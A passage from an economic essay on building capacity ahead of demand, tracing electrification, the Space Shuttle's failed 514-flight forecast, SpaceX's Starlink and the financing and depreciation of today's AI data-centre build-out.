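The increase in the gap from 11.3 to 15.9 per cent adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over those 13 years. Productivity growth had fallen by more than one percentage point after the boom of the late 1990s, so hidden investment can explain only a small part of the slowdown. The method also depends on investors valuing companies correctly, so during a bubble it would count inflated share prices as hidden assets.

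### When delay becomes an excuse

Supporters of any disappointing technology can use David's history and the J-curve to excuse it, just as they can use Helpman and Trajtenberg's model. David chose the dynamo knowing that it had eventually succeeded. Insull's electric trucks failed even though they had cheap power, a determined backer and a network of garages, and in 1910 a supporter could have made the same argument for giving them more time.

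The history also doesn't provide a timetable for other transitions. David (1989), in *Computer And Dynamo*, a longer version of the study, stressed that such transitions depend on particular circumstances and earlier choices. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, compared computing with steam and electricity and found that computing's contribution to growth was already relatively large before 1995. This suggests that the productivity paradox arose partly because people expected too much of computers.

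The argument that benefits are only delayed is more convincing when the obstacles are named and are visibly disappearing. By 1904 an observer could have listed old buildings, unsuitable machine tools and expensive purchased power as obstacles, and checked on each every few years. The argument is stronger still if businesses that have already reorganised are doing better than similar ones that haven't. Crocker's reports were evidence of this kind, though a fair comparison would also have included factories that had installed motors and been disappointed.

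Even if general capacity eventually benefits its users, investors need income sooner. Lighting, and later trams, paid for the generators during the decades when manufacturers were still learning how to use motors. Insull recalled that Edison's early stations in New York, Milan and Appleton, Wisconsin, were earning a substantial return within about two or three years, whereas gas had taken 24 years.

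## The Space Shuttle: launch capacity whose traffic did not come

Grand Coulee's builders found customers for its power, although they could not say in advance who would buy most of it. NASA, the American space agency, had a detailed list of missions for its Space Shuttle, but most of them never took place. The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, whereas the economists who assessed it for NASA had based their analysis on more than 500 flights by 1990.

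NASA proposed the Shuttle as Apollo was ending. Rockets of the time flew once, then fell into the sea or burned up. The Shuttle's winged orbiter would carry a crew and satellites into orbit, glide back to a runway and, after servicing, fly again. NASA wanted the Shuttle to replace nearly all its rockets because NASA needed many flights to justify the development cost.

### The forecast of 514 flights

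NASA hired Mathematica, a consulting firm chaired by the game theorist Oskar Morgenstern. Mathematica's first report, in May 1971, assumed 736 flights between 1978 and 1990. *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System* (Heiss and Morgenstern, 1972) cut this to 624 flights between 1979 and 1990, or 514 without some of the military missions, which is about 43 a year. The lower figure looked cautious, because American launches between 1964 and 1969 had been equivalent to 61 Shuttle flights a year. Mathematica calculated that the Shuttle would break even at 25 to 30 flights a year.

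The study compared the cost of the same space programme with three kinds of launch vehicle.

| Cost to 1990, billions of 1970 dollars | Existing rockets | New throwaway rockets | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing and buying launch vehicles | 1.6 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| Launches | 10.6 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| Satellites and other payloads | 29.8 | 29.0 | 22.5 |
| **Total** | **42.0** | **39.7** | **34.7** |

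Spread over 514 flights, the fixed cost came to $14.5 million a flight, and each launch added $9.3 million. The total of $23.8 million a flight is a little over $100 million in 2010 prices.

The first two rows total $12.2 billion for the Shuttle and the same for existing rockets, so the Shuttle would not have made reaching orbit any cheaper. The whole saving of $7.3 billion came from payloads. Mathematica assumed that crews would bring satellites back to Earth and that engineers would refurbish them for roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the price of new ones. Most of the valuable satellites were too high for the orbiter to reach, so the plan also needed a Space Tug, a small reusable craft that would fetch them.

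NASA never built the tug, but in 1984 astronauts recovered two communications satellites stranded in low orbits. Engineers refurbished both satellites, which went back into space in 1990 on single-use rockets.

### What a flight really cost

Pielke and Radford Byerly calculated that the shuttle cost more than $192 billion in 2010 dollars from 1971 to 2010 (Pielke 2011, *Space Shuttle Costs*). That is about $1.5 billion a flight, roughly 14 times Mathematica's figure.

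The low number of flights explains much of the difference. Suppose NASA had met all of Mathematica's cost estimates but flown only 4.5 times a year, the Shuttle's average over its 30 years in service.

| Millions of 1970 dollars per flight | 43 flights a year | 4.5 flights a year |
|---|---|---|
| Flights in 12 years | 514 | 54 |
| Share of the fixed cost | 14.5 | 138.0 |
| Launch | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| **Total** | **23.8** | **147.3** |

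Even without cost overruns, flying so few missions would have raised the cost per flight sixfold, to about $700 million in 2010 prices. Buying fewer orbiters would have cut the fixed cost by only about an eighth. The rest of the actual $1.5 billion per flight came from costs that Mathematica did not foresee, above all the large permanent workforce.

Pielke's yearly figures show that shuttle spending depended little on the number of flights. In 1997 NASA spent $4.1 billion on eight flights, or $517 million each. In 1999 it spent $3.9 billion on three, or $1.3 billion each. A straight line fitted to the figures for 1995 to 2002 gives a fixed cost of about $3.4 billion a year plus about $95 million per flight. On that basis, 43 flights a year would have cost about $175 million each, which is not wildly different from the forecast. But this assumes that the same orbiters, buildings and staff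 could have handled 43 flights, and NASA never flew more than nine in a year.

### Why it flew so seldom

NASA expected to prepare an orbiter for its next flight in about two weeks. Its fastest turnaround was 54 days, in 1985. Workers had to inspect more than 20,000 heat-resistant tiles, few of them alike, and take out the main engines for checks.

The success of the X-15 rocket plane had made reuse look easier than this. Three X-15s made 198 powered flights between 1959 and 1968, and according to the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a modest ground crew handled most of the maintenance. But a craft returning from orbit travels at nearly four times the X-15's top speed. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so each kilogram of the orbiter had to shed about 15 times as much energy on the way down.

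The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, questioned the plan. Its *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973) found that NASA expected to launch the Shuttle with fewer people than the Titan IIIC needed, though the Titan was a smaller rocket with no crew. NASA also planned on losing no more than one orbiter in the first 1,000 flights. It lost two in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and fourteen astronauts died.

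After the Challenger accident, NASA grounded the Shuttle for 32 months and became more careful, which slowed it down. President Reagan ended the Shuttle's commercial satellite launches, and the Air Force returned to single-use rockets. Both decisions were reasonable, since few satellites justify risking seven lives, but they removed most of the customers that the forecast relied on.

Both accidents began in parts that NASA had chosen partly to save money. The original design, with two reusable winged stages, would have cost $12.8 billion to develop and $4.6 million a flight. The White House would not pay that much, so NASA put an orbiter beside a throwaway fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters. A leaking booster joint destroyed Challenger, and insulating foam from the tank fatally damaged Columbia's wing. By Mathematica's figures, the cheaper design was still the right choice, since it saved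 over $5 billion at the start and added only about $2.4 billion to the cost of 514 launches. Those figures leave out the added danger, though the original design might have had other dangers.

### Where the demand estimates came from

Mathematica based its traffic forecast on a list of missions supplied by NASA, which wanted to build the Shuttle. Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011) says NASA enlisted economists "to make the case". The economists were more careful than this suggests. They tried nearly 200 variations of the list and wrote that "any investment can only be justified by its goals". But the variations all started from NASA's list, and the lowest total in their main charts was about 400 flights.

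NASA's forecast rose from 440 flights to 581 and then, while GAO was checking the figures, to 779. The last change raised the claimed saving from $5.2 billion to $16 billion, and nearly all of the increase came from payload estimates. GAO warned that the number of flights might be more uncertain than the cost of the vehicles. Even with 581 flights, it found no saving by 1990 once it discounted future costs at 10 per cent a year. On that basis the Shuttle would cost $14.4 billion, compared with $14.2 billion for existing rockets and $13.4 billion for new throwaway ones. NASA replied that economics had never been the main justification for the Shuttle.

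The launch rate of the 1960s was also a poor guide to later demand. Many of those rockets had carried spy satellites that worked for only days or weeks, while the satellites that replaced them worked for years. In 1980, before the Shuttle had flown, the United States launched fewer than 20 rockets into orbit. Even if the Shuttle had carried all of their payloads, it would not have broken even.

New users might have filled the gap if the price had fallen far enough. In a booklet reproduced in American Spacecraft's *More, Better, Cheaper*, NASA promised launches for one-third to two-thirds of what throwaway rockets cost. That estimate excluded development costs and assumed more than 50 flights a year. NASA therefore charged its early commercial customers much less than it was spending, and most of them still owned the kind of communications satellite rockets already launched.

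Mathematica's table suggests why the traffic did not come. Launches on existing rockets made up only a quarter of the cost of the space programme. Halving the price of a launch would have cut a typical user's total bill by about an eighth, and few new users could have afforded a satellite as a result. To attract more traffic, cheap launches needed cheap satellites as well, and nobody was making those in quantity.

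### What the Shuttle did make possible

The Shuttle did some things no other vehicle of its time could do. The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in 1990 with a misshapen mirror that blurred its pictures. Astronauts fitted correcting optics in 1993, and crews went back four more times, the last in 2009, to replace worn parts and install better instruments. Shuttles also made 37 trips to the International Space Station, carrying most of its American, European and Japanese sections. People have lived on the station continuously since 2000.

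It is hard to say whether this was worth the money. Pielke and Byerly put the average cost of a flight from 1982 to 2010 at about $1.2 billion. Five visits to Hubble therefore cost $6 billion, enough that building new telescopes instead would have been worth considering. But with the Shuttle already built and staffed, an extra flight cost perhaps a tenth of the average, and at that price repairing Hubble was a bargain. Both uses were also NASA's own, and the agency had wanted a space station since before it won approval for the Shuttle, so neither shows outsiders finding new uses for cheap access to orbit.

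People who believe that capacity finds its uses usually mean cheap capacity, which the Shuttle never provided. It failed partly for engineering reasons. Still, it shows that a builder can spend heavily on a general capacity for decades without reaching the price at which new uses would appear.

Critics could see this happening fairly early. In 1992, using eight years of operating records, Pielke and Byerly projected an average cost of $800 million a flight for 1991 to 2010. The actual figure was about $1 billion. Even they overestimated traffic, expecting eight flights a year when the average was 4.7.

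### How SpaceX filled its own rockets

SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, made reuse work with the Falcon 9, a simpler machine than the Shuttle. The Falcon 9 usually flies without a crew. Its first stage lands upright and flies again, while the upper stage is thrown away. The launch figures in Charting the Rubicon's *SpaceX S1 chart pack* come from the company's filing for its 2026 share offering.

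| Falcon launches | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| For SpaceX itself, mostly Starlink | 63 | 122 |
| For other customers | 33 | 43 |
| **Total** | **96** | **165** |

SpaceX thus made more launches in 2025 than the Shuttle did in 30 years. Spaceflight Now's *Live coverage* (2026) records the 700th Falcon launch on 13 September 2026. SpaceX says in its amended share prospectus, the *S-1/A*, that it has launched more than 80 per cent of all mass sent to orbit each year since 2023.

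Most of that mass is SpaceX's own. Its internet service, Starlink, used about 9,600 satellites in March 2026. Starlink accounts for most of the launches SpaceX makes for itself, and those launches made up 59 of the 69 added between 2023 and 2025. Via Satellite's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026) reports that Starlink was the largest source of the company's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, while the segment that sells launches and crew flights brought in $4 billion.

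Intel also spent money to create demand for its own products, but mostly by helping other firms build complementary ones. SpaceX built the complements itself, mass-producing the satellites, making the customers' terminals and selling the subscriptions. That solved the problem of costly payloads, which had limited the Shuttle's market. The service seems profitable, with earnings of 63 per cent of revenue in 2025 on SpaceX's adjusted measure. But that measure excludes depreciation, which is a serious omission because a satellite lasts only about five years.

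Starlink is good evidence that cheap launches can support a large new business, but weaker evidence for building capacity first and waiting for others to find a use. This is because people were already paying for internet access, and SpaceX chose and funded this use itself. Outside customers bought 43 launches in 2025, which happens to be the number Mathematica had assumed for each year of the 1980s.

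Relying on one customer is risky, even when that customer is the company itself. Wall (2026) reports in *A vision of the future* that November 2026 was the first month in four years in which SpaceX launched no Starlink satellites on Falcon 9. The company has begun putting newer satellites on Starship, its much larger rocket. Starship will also need a great deal of traffic, and SpaceX again plans to supply some of it, by launching data centres into orbit from as early as 2028.

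### The precedents people forget

People who argue that uses will be found for capacity once it is built usually cite railways, electricity and computer chips. These examples, like Rosenberg's list of inventions, are all successes. Capacity that nobody needed has fewer customers and company histories, and people have less reason to write about it.

Capacity programmes can seem far more successful than they are if historians write mostly about the successes. Suppose that 30 of 100 programmes find valuable uses, and that historians write about 90 per cent of the successes but only 10 per cent of the failures. A reader would find 27 successes and 7 failures, and would conclude that such programmes succeed 79 per cent of the time. The true rate is 30 per cent, and reading more histories selected in the same way would not correct the error.

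Failures are easy to find. Iridium spent about $5 billion on a satellite telephone network and went bankrupt in 1999, nine months after opening it. New owners bought the satellites for about $25 million and built a business on them. Airlines placed dozens of provisional orders for Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed at public expense, but only the two countries' national airlines bought it. Montreal's Mirabel airport opened in 1975 with plans for some 50 million passengers a year, but it never handled much more than 3 million and lost its last passenger flights in 2004.

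These are still famous failures, and adding a few of them to a list of famous successes doesn't make a fair sample. A researcher would need to choose cases by what people knew when the money was spent, perhaps by taking every programme above a certain size from old budgets, share prospectuses and trade magazines, including those abandoned halfway. The researcher would also have to decide in advance what counts as success and by when. Iridium's satellites found users, for example, but its first investors lost nearly everything, and British railways look very different after 7 years than after 60.

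Nobody appears to have compiled a complete list of capacity programmes, so nobody knows how often their capacity is put to valuable use. Even a complete list would have fewer independent cases than entries. The fibre companies of the 1990s all relied on the same mistaken belief about internet traffic, so two dozen bankruptcies among them are closer to one piece of evidence than to 24.

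## The AI build-out: what the money buys and what it must earn

Building data centres for AI is the most expensive capacity programme in the world. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, tracks the capital spending of nine companies: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the United States, and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports TrendForce's October forecast that the nine will spend $957 billion in 2026, slightly more than twice their 2025 total, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027.

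IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) estimated that about 75 per cent of what the five American companies were then forecast to spend in 2026 was directly for AI.

### Dearer parts and real capacity

Spending has grown faster than capacity because components now cost much more. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) reports that contract prices for server memory rose 64 per cent in the second half of 2025 and forecasts a further rise of about 270 per cent in 2026. Memory that cost $100 in mid-2025 would then cost about $600 (100 × 1.64 × 3.7).

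TrendForce expected memory to take 47 per cent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. With 2025 spending set at 100, its August forecast puts their total spending at 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027. On these figures, spending on everything except memory would fall from 105 in 2026 to 95 in 2027. The 68 per cent may be too high, since it leaves less than a third for processors, networks, buildings and power. Lightsource (2026), a blog post from a company that sells purchasing software, cites an RBC estimate that rising memory prices caused only about a third of the increase in big cloud companies' spending in 2026.

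Electrical power is a better measure of computing capacity than dollars spent. 钛媒体's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元、2028年1.4万亿美元，算力翻四倍* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects the capacity of five companies to grow from about 30 gigawatts in 2025 to 120 gigawatts in 2028. The companies are Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Because newer chips do more work per watt, the computing they can do should grow more than fourfold.

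### The build-out as a share of the economy

Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, puts hyperscalers' capital spending at 1.4 per cent of GDP in 2025 and, on analysts' consensus forecasts, at about 3 per cent a year from 2027 to 2029. Both figures are above the 2000 peak in telecommunications spending (1.2 per cent) but well below the 2005 peak in American housing (6.6 per cent) and British railway spending in 1847 (7.3 per cent). But AI spending is growing unusually fast, by 1.7 percentage points of GDP in two years, and Slok warns that it could shrink at a similar pace.

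How much a collapse would hurt the United States depends partly on where the equipment comes from. If an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100, so American GDP does not change. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) found that American spending on computers grew at yearly rates of 104, 62 and 46 per cent in the first three quarters of 2025, but that its contribution to GDP growth was much smaller after subtracting imports.

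Forecasters disagree about how soon a slowdown will come. They count different companies, so their growth rates are safer to compare than their totals. 文 (2026) collects the forecasts from JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Entext and Capital Economics in *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*. The UBS figures come from Reuters' *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. Morgan Stanley's come from 张's *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”！摩根士丹利将2027年投资额上调至1.5万亿美元* and Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (2026).

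| Forecaster | What the forecast covers | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | AI-related capital spending | Almost 100% | Close to flat by early 2028 |
| TrendForce | The nine companies listed above | 60% | – |
| Morgan Stanley, including leases | Hyperscalers and newer, specialised cloud firms | 60% | 14% |
| Morgan Stanley, 8 November | Eight large companies | – | 7% |
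| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers | 50% | – |
| UBS | Hyperscalers | 25% | 6% |
| Entext | Hyperscalers | About 25% | – |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | – | −10% |

Capital Economics thinks its 10 per cent fall would take only about 0.1 percentage points off American growth and would hurt Asian economies more, which fits the point about imports. A collapse on the scale of the housing bust would be far worse.

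Even forecasts for the current year have been unreliable. In May, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) put the nine companies' spending for 2026 at $830 billion, $127 billion less than its October figure. There are also some early signs of caution. 文 reports that Alibaba may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres, and that Tencent is weighing what its AI spending in 2028 will bring in.

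### Who is lending the money

The largest technology companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) covers Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. It forecasts that capital spending at all six will exceed the cash from their operations in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029.

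They are borrowing to fill the gap. According to 文, JPMorgan expects AI companies to sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026. According to *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026), the bank thought in August that hyperscalers could issue another $1.7 trillion of such debt. But lenders have become a little warier. 金融界's *小摩：AI资本开支持续扩张 科技企业今年发债规模或达5400亿美元* (2026) reports that after heavy borrowing in June and July, the extra interest investors demanded from some hyperscalers rose by about 0.15 percentage points. On $450 billion of bonds, that increase would add only $675 million a year in interest. Oracle is in a weaker position because S&P lowered its credit rating and its bonds were trading almost like junk.

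Some of the commitments do not count as capital spending. 张 reports that hyperscalers have signed more than $1.1 trillion of data-centre leases that have not started. Such a lease works much like a loan to buy the building, but it does not appear in the spending totals that companies give investors. S&P also points to residual value guarantees, in which a company promises to cover a lender's or landlord's loss if an asset is worth less than expected when the lease ends.

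Suppliers are taking on risk too. According to a Reuters report cited by Lightsource, Nvidia will back OpenAI's 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio with up to $105 billion of credit support. This resembles Lucent's loans to its telecommunications customers in the 1990s, although Nvidia is much stronger financially, since $105 billion is less than its profit for two recent quarters. But OpenAI would be most likely to need the support if demand for AI fell, when Nvidia's profits would probably be falling too.

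Debt also makes timing more important, as American railway companies found after 1873.

### How computation becomes capability

AI developers have an unusual reason to expect results from more spending. A scaling law is a measured regularity by which a model's prediction error falls as computation, data and model size grow. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each one predicted the next piece of text. The error fell along a smooth curve:

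error ∝ C^(−b)

where C is the amount of computation used in training. With b = 0.05, ten times the computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11 per cent. A hundred times the computation cuts it by 21 per cent. Halving the error takes about a million times as much (2^20).

At constant prices, a developer that had spent $1 million on training would therefore need to spend $1 trillion to halve the error this way. In practice, chips get cheaper and researchers find more efficient methods, so the real cost is lower. A small cut in error can also matter a great deal if it lets a model do a new task. But the formula does not predict which tasks those will be or whether customers will pay for them.

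Developers have several times changed what they measure. At first they mostly compared models by their number of weights, or parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 had 175 billion parameters. Kaplan's team had advised that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that this advice was wrong, and that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training a model, Chinchilla, with roughly the same computation as their earlier model, Gopher. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of text.

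| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training text, in tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Approximate calculations | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Score on a broad test of knowledge | 60% | 67.5% |

Chinchilla did better with a quarter of the weights, so the weight count that companies had been advertising was a poor guide to quality, much as clock speed was for the Pentium 4. Having fewer weights also made Chinchilla cheaper to run.

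Developers next began to use more computation after a model had learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers also let models work longer on each question, which adds to inference, the computation that runs a model for its users. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to work on each question. On a mathematics competition for American school students, its earlier GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems, while o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each and 83 per cent when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts.

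The same chips can do all of this work, so investors in computing capacity do not lose everything when one method stops giving good results. But the company pays for training only once, so its cost per answer falls as the model is used more. If training costs $1 billion, it adds 10 cents to each answer when the model answers 10 billion questions, and 1 cent when it answers 100 billion. The cost per answer of thinking longer does not fall with more customers, because the company pays for that computation again with every question.

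Casado (2025), in *Bitter Economics*, argues that AI has made it possible to turn large amounts of capital into working software. Ordinary software projects could not absorb so much money, because adding programmers to a late project often slows it down. AI developers can instead buy more chips and data, which a small team can use. Casado is a partner at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI developers. He concedes that AI is often a very inefficient way to solve a problem, and thinks it works best on tasks that are hard to specify but whose results people can check.

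### Are scaling laws a new Moore's law?

Moore's law helped the chip industry plan, because suppliers could invest for the same date. Scaling laws help AI investors in a similar way. A developer can train several small models, fit a curve to their errors and estimate the error of a much larger model before paying for it, which makes it easier to ask investors for the money.

Scaling laws are also a weaker planning tool than Moore's law in other ways. A scaling law has computation on the axis where Moore's law had dates, and it gives no date or price. For decades Moore's law also brought a lower cost per component, whereas a scaling law describes how much more computation a developer must buy. AI companies also have no public roadmap like the one chip makers used, so they learn about one another's plans mostly from spending forecasts, power contracts and large chip orders.

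Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, said in Berkeley on 1 August 2026 that the industry will keep investing "as long as those scaling curves continue", according to Lightsource. He called the build-out the biggest scientific bet civilization has ever made. He said that only railway building had cost more, but that "the railroads were not a scientific bet", because engineers already understood the technology and were only unsure whether the lines would make money.

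Sekhon's comparison of size leaves out housing, which took a larger share of American GDP in 2005 than AI does now. His distinction between bets on demand and bets on feasibility is more useful. Railway promoters knew that a locomotive could pull a train but misjudged how much traffic there would be. AI investors do not know how capable the next models will be, so they face some of the uncertainty about feasibility that General Groves faced in the Manhattan Project.

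But they also face the railway promoters' uncertainty. Sekhon also said that if revenue were already high enough to sustain the spending, AI would be "a commercial reality" and not a scientific bet. That conflates whether the technology works with whether it earns enough to repay the investment. The fibre companies had proven technology but too little revenue, and an AI model could likewise do everything its developers hoped while competition kept its price too low to repay them. Sekhon did acknowledge the risk of an "AI air pocket", in which companies spend the money, revenue comes late and markets react.

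### What $1 trillion of assets must earn

The yearly earnings that repay an investment K over n years, with a return of r on the money still outstanding, are

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

With K at $1 trillion and r at 10 per cent, the required earnings depend heavily on useful life. These amounts must be left over after electricity, staff and other running costs.

| Assets | Earnings needed each year |
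|---|---|
| All last 3 years | $402 billion |
| All last 5 years | $264 billion |
| All last 7 years | $205 billion |
| All last 40 years | $102 billion |
| 60% last 5 years, 40% last 40 years | $199 billion |

The last row uses an invented split between computing equipment on one side and buildings and power supply on the other. With that split, the nine companies' spending in 2026 must earn about $190 billion a year, and their spending in 2027 must earn another $300 billion. Some of that will come from ordinary cloud services and advertising, because not all of the spending is for AI.

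Delay costs much more when assets are short-lived. If $1 trillion of five-year equipment sits unused for its first year and still becomes obsolete on the same date, it must earn $347 billion in each of the remaining four years, 32 per cent more than before. For a 40-year asset, the increase is about 10 per cent. Data centres face such delays. Lightsource quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, describing "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" for lack of powered buildings.

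### How long an AI chip can earn money

Nobody has a long record of how today's AI chips age, because companies only began buying them in such numbers in 2023. The companies' accounts use managers' estimates, which differ. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half years.

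Rental contracts are better evidence because they record prices that customers have agreed to pay. In November 2025 CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said a customer had renewed a large contract for Nvidia's H100 chips at within 5 per cent of the original price. The H100 had gone on sale three years earlier. This suggests that three years is too pessimistic an estimate of a good chip's useful life, but CoreWeave chose the example, and it comes from a period of shortage, when customers who cannot get new chips will pay well for old ones. Prices may fall as supply grows, much as established railways looked very profitable in 1845, before the new lines opened.

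A chip may lose its most lucrative use long before it stops working. In Sequoia's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, the investor David Cahn reports that some industry experts expect that no company will train two leading models in the same data centre, because by the time the first model is ready, the data centre's chips are outdated and rivals are building larger clusters. The owner can move the older chips to inference or smaller models, but there has to be demand for that work, and it has to pay enough.

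When electricity is scarce, it can make sense to replace chips that still work. According to 文, JPMorgan expects companies to add 151 gigawatts of data centres between 2027 and 2031 for $7 trillion, or about $46 million a megawatt. If 60 per cent of that is computing equipment, filling an existing megawatt with new chips costs about $28 million. Recovering that over five years with a 10 per cent return takes about $7.3 million a year. Replacing working chips is therefore profitable once new ones would earn over $7.3 million a year more from the same megawatt. When power is plentiful, the owner can run the old chips alongside the new ones.

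Buildings and power equipment last much longer. Amazon generally assumes a building will last 40 years, and a grid connection or gas turbine can serve for decades and supply other users if AI companies leave. But a data centre is more specialised than an office, and Cahn notes that its power and cooling needs keep changing with the chips. A company with a 20-year lease will probably need about four generations of equipment.

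In this respect AI compares badly with fibre, where much of the money went into trenches and cable that later owners could reuse. In a data centre, the short-lived equipment probably costs more than everything else. If AI companies went bankrupt and their demand disappeared for ten years, the next owners would get useful buildings and power supplies but almost worthless chips.

The more optimistic profit estimates also depend on how long the equipment lasts. 张 reports that Morgan Stanley expects new computing capacity to return 25 to 50 per cent a year on the capital invested. In a hypothetical case, $100 of equipment brings in $50 a year after running costs. If it lasts five years, it loses $20 of value a year, leaving an annual profit of $30, or 30 per cent of the original cost. If it lasts three years, it loses about $33 a year, leaving about $17.

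Carpinelli and colleagues calculated that new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP through the services they sell as through their construction, but they assumed prices and use would stay at current levels. Falling prices would reduce the contribution from services, and fibre prices collapsed once there was too much capacity.

A company can earn high returns on last year's data centres and still have negative cash flow because it is spending even more on next year's. It can't do this forever without new lenders or shareholders. S&P's forecasts generally assume that revenue growth will speed up in 2028 and that spending will grow more slowly.

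### Why companies build ahead of revenue

In a 2024 essay, *AI's $600B Question*, Cahn estimated how much revenue AI would have to earn each year to justify the spending on it. He started from Nvidia's expected sales of about $150 billion a year. He doubled this to cover the rest of a data centre's costs, then doubled it again so that the companies renting the computing could make a gross margin of 50 per cent, which gave $600 billion. Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2026 were running at about $430 billion a year, so the same method would now give $1.7 trillion.

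This figure is closer to the revenue one year's chips must bring in over their lifetime than to the revenue AI needs this year. If the chips last five years, customers would have to spend about $340 billion a year on what they produce. Yearly revenue would need to reach $1.7 trillion only if companies kept buying chips at the current rate for several years, but they plan to buy at roughly that rate or faster.

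In 2025, Cahn went further in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, writing that "nothing short of AGI" could justify the spending then proposed for the next decade. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He thought this partly because progress had tapered off despite larger training clusters. Models have improved very quickly since then, which weakens that part of his argument. His worry about revenue does not depend on it, because better models still have to earn enough to repay the lenders.

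In *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, Cahn explains how competition could make companies build this fast even if they have judged demand correctly. He imagines a company that knows AI will be as important as the internet and has no competitors. It would build slowly, learn from its first data centres and wait for some revenue. Real cloud companies cannot wait, because a rival might take their customers or buy up the available land and power.

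Suppose two cloud companies can each build now or wait. If both wait, each gains 10. If only one builds, it gains 15 and the other loses 20. If both build, there is too much capacity and each loses 5. Each company does better by building whatever its rival does, because it gains 15 instead of 10 if the rival waits and loses 5 instead of 20 if the rival builds. Both therefore build and lose money, although both would have gained if both had waited.

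Direct rivals can invest too much because each threatens the other, which is the opposite of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's waiting problem. This helps explain why companies keep raising their budgets while analysts ask about revenue. It also means heavy spending by well-informed companies is poor evidence that they expect the industry as a whole to profit.

Shareholders may not support the build-out indefinitely. Gulf Times' *Shifting AI market narrative amid dizzying capex projections* (2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 per cent on 29 October after it announced negative free cash flow of $9.07 billion. If building lowers a company's share price, the payoffs in the example change, and waiting can become the better choice.

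### Who may keep the gains

Jerry Neumann, a retired venture investor, argues in an essay for Colossus that customers will get most of the value from AI. He compares AI with the shipping container, which transformed world trade but made very few investors rich.

Malcom McLean's company launched the first container ship in 1956. Once containers looked workable, around 1965, their advantages were so obvious that every large shipping line entered the business. The lines spent about $10 billion on container ships between 1967 and 1972, had too many for years and cut prices to fill them. McLean sold the company in 1969, and Neumann can name only one other person who made a fortune from container shipping itself in those years. The larger gains went to businesses that used cheap transport well, such as IKEA and Walmart, and to their customers.

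Neumann contrasts AI with the personal computer. In the 1970s IBM and other established companies did not take small computers seriously, which gave new firms time to grow. The largest technology companies are already competing to build AI, so Neumann expects a few of them to end up with the models and to compete away much of the profit. He thinks companies building products on those models will also struggle, because the model owners can raise prices or copy successful products.

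Cahn disagrees about those products. In *The Great AI Irony*, he accepts that makers of scarce equipment are earning the most now, but expects competition to reduce their profits and applications to create the most value in the long run. He argues that model owners cannot compete in every market at once, and that an application company learns more about its customers each year. Cahn's firm invests in such companies, so he stands to gain if he is right, but the same history of expensive machines becoming cheap supports part of his case.

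Nvidia is the strongest counterexample to Neumann so far. AI chips were obviously valuable by 2023, yet Nvidia still keeps more than half of its revenue as profit. Companies evidently have protections from competition besides surprise. Nvidia had CUDA and the programmers trained in it, whereas a shipping line could buy much the same ships as its rivals.

Neumann also thinks AI could start a new wave of invention only if people can experiment with it cheaply and without permission. Models that anyone can download and modify already allow some of this, although training a leading model is still far too expensive for an individual. Cheap experiments would help people find new uses, but free or inexpensive models make it harder for the companies that paid for the largest data centres to charge high prices.

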